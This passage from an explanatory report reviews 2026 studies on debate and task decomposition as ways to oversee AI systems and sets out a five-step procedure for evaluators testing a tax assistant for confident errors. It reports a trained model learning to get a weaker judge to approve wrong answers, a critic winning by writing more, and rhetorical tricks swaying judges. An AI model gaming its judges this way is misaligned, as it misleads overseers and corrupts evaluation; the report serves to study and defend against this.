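Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this by asking judges to choose between a true and a false statement on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one adviser argue for a single answer did not improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

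Rhetoric can still sway human judges regardless of the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used techniques such as jargon, extra length or fallacious arguments. These shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so rhetoric that wasn't selected this way might have a smaller effect.

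Debate seems to help AI judges under narrower conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems, with a critic free to agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an evaluator can test whether both conditions hold before relying on a debate.

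Developers can also use debate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to approve wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and held up as training continued. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques because, in early experiments, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing more.

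Debate doesn't remove errors that both sides share, because a critic that learned the same outdated tax deadline will agree with the wrong answer. Assigning the two sides different answers avoids this only if one of those answers is right.

Breaking a task into parts can make it easier to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) divided each question into an average of 8.86 smaller ones and sent a person the roughly 20% on which the AI system's confidence was below 0.8. Of the methods tested, only this kind of delegation produced any right answers on Humanity's Last Exam, where people could look up the answers to the smaller questions they were given. But the AI system answered the other 80% itself, with an average confidence of 0.94. The 500 tax errors in the running example had 95% confidence, so this method would not have sent any of them to a person. An evaluator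 who uses it should also send people a random sample of the confident answers.

### A procedure for the evaluator

1. State the feared error precisely enough that two people would agree on whether an answer is an example of it. "The model confidently gives tax rules that are no longer in force" is testable, whereas "the model is unreliable on tax" is not. Record an initial estimate of how likely the error is and the reasons for it.

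2. Choose checks that would fail for different reasons. For tax rules, these might be an expert's answer key based on current statutes, a probe of the model's activations, and a comparison with later decisions by the tax authority. Three AI judges from different companies are a weaker combination, because they often share errors.

3. Run every check on the same realistic planted errors, and on enough correct material to measure false alarms. Record which errors each check misses. If nobody can construct realistic examples of the feared error, as may be true of some safety assessments, there is no measured detection rate, and a pass should change the initial estimate very little.

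4. Combine the results using the share of planted errors that all the checks miss. Suppose the initial estimate is 20% and the evaluator wants to reduce it to 5%. If 95% of sound models pass every check, no more than 20% of flawed ones may do so. To show this with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 14 independent planted errors with none missed by every check, or 22 with one missed.

5. Before running the checks, write down the results that would stop deployment and the number of attempts allowed. If a flawed model has an even chance of passing a check each time, it will pass at least one of five attempts 97% of the time, so repeating a failed check until it passes makes the result almost worthless. For the tax assistant, one rule might be to stop if an expert confirms a confident wrong answer that would change what a user owes. Another should be to stop if the checks together miss more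 planted errors than the plan allows, even if they find nothing wrong with the model.
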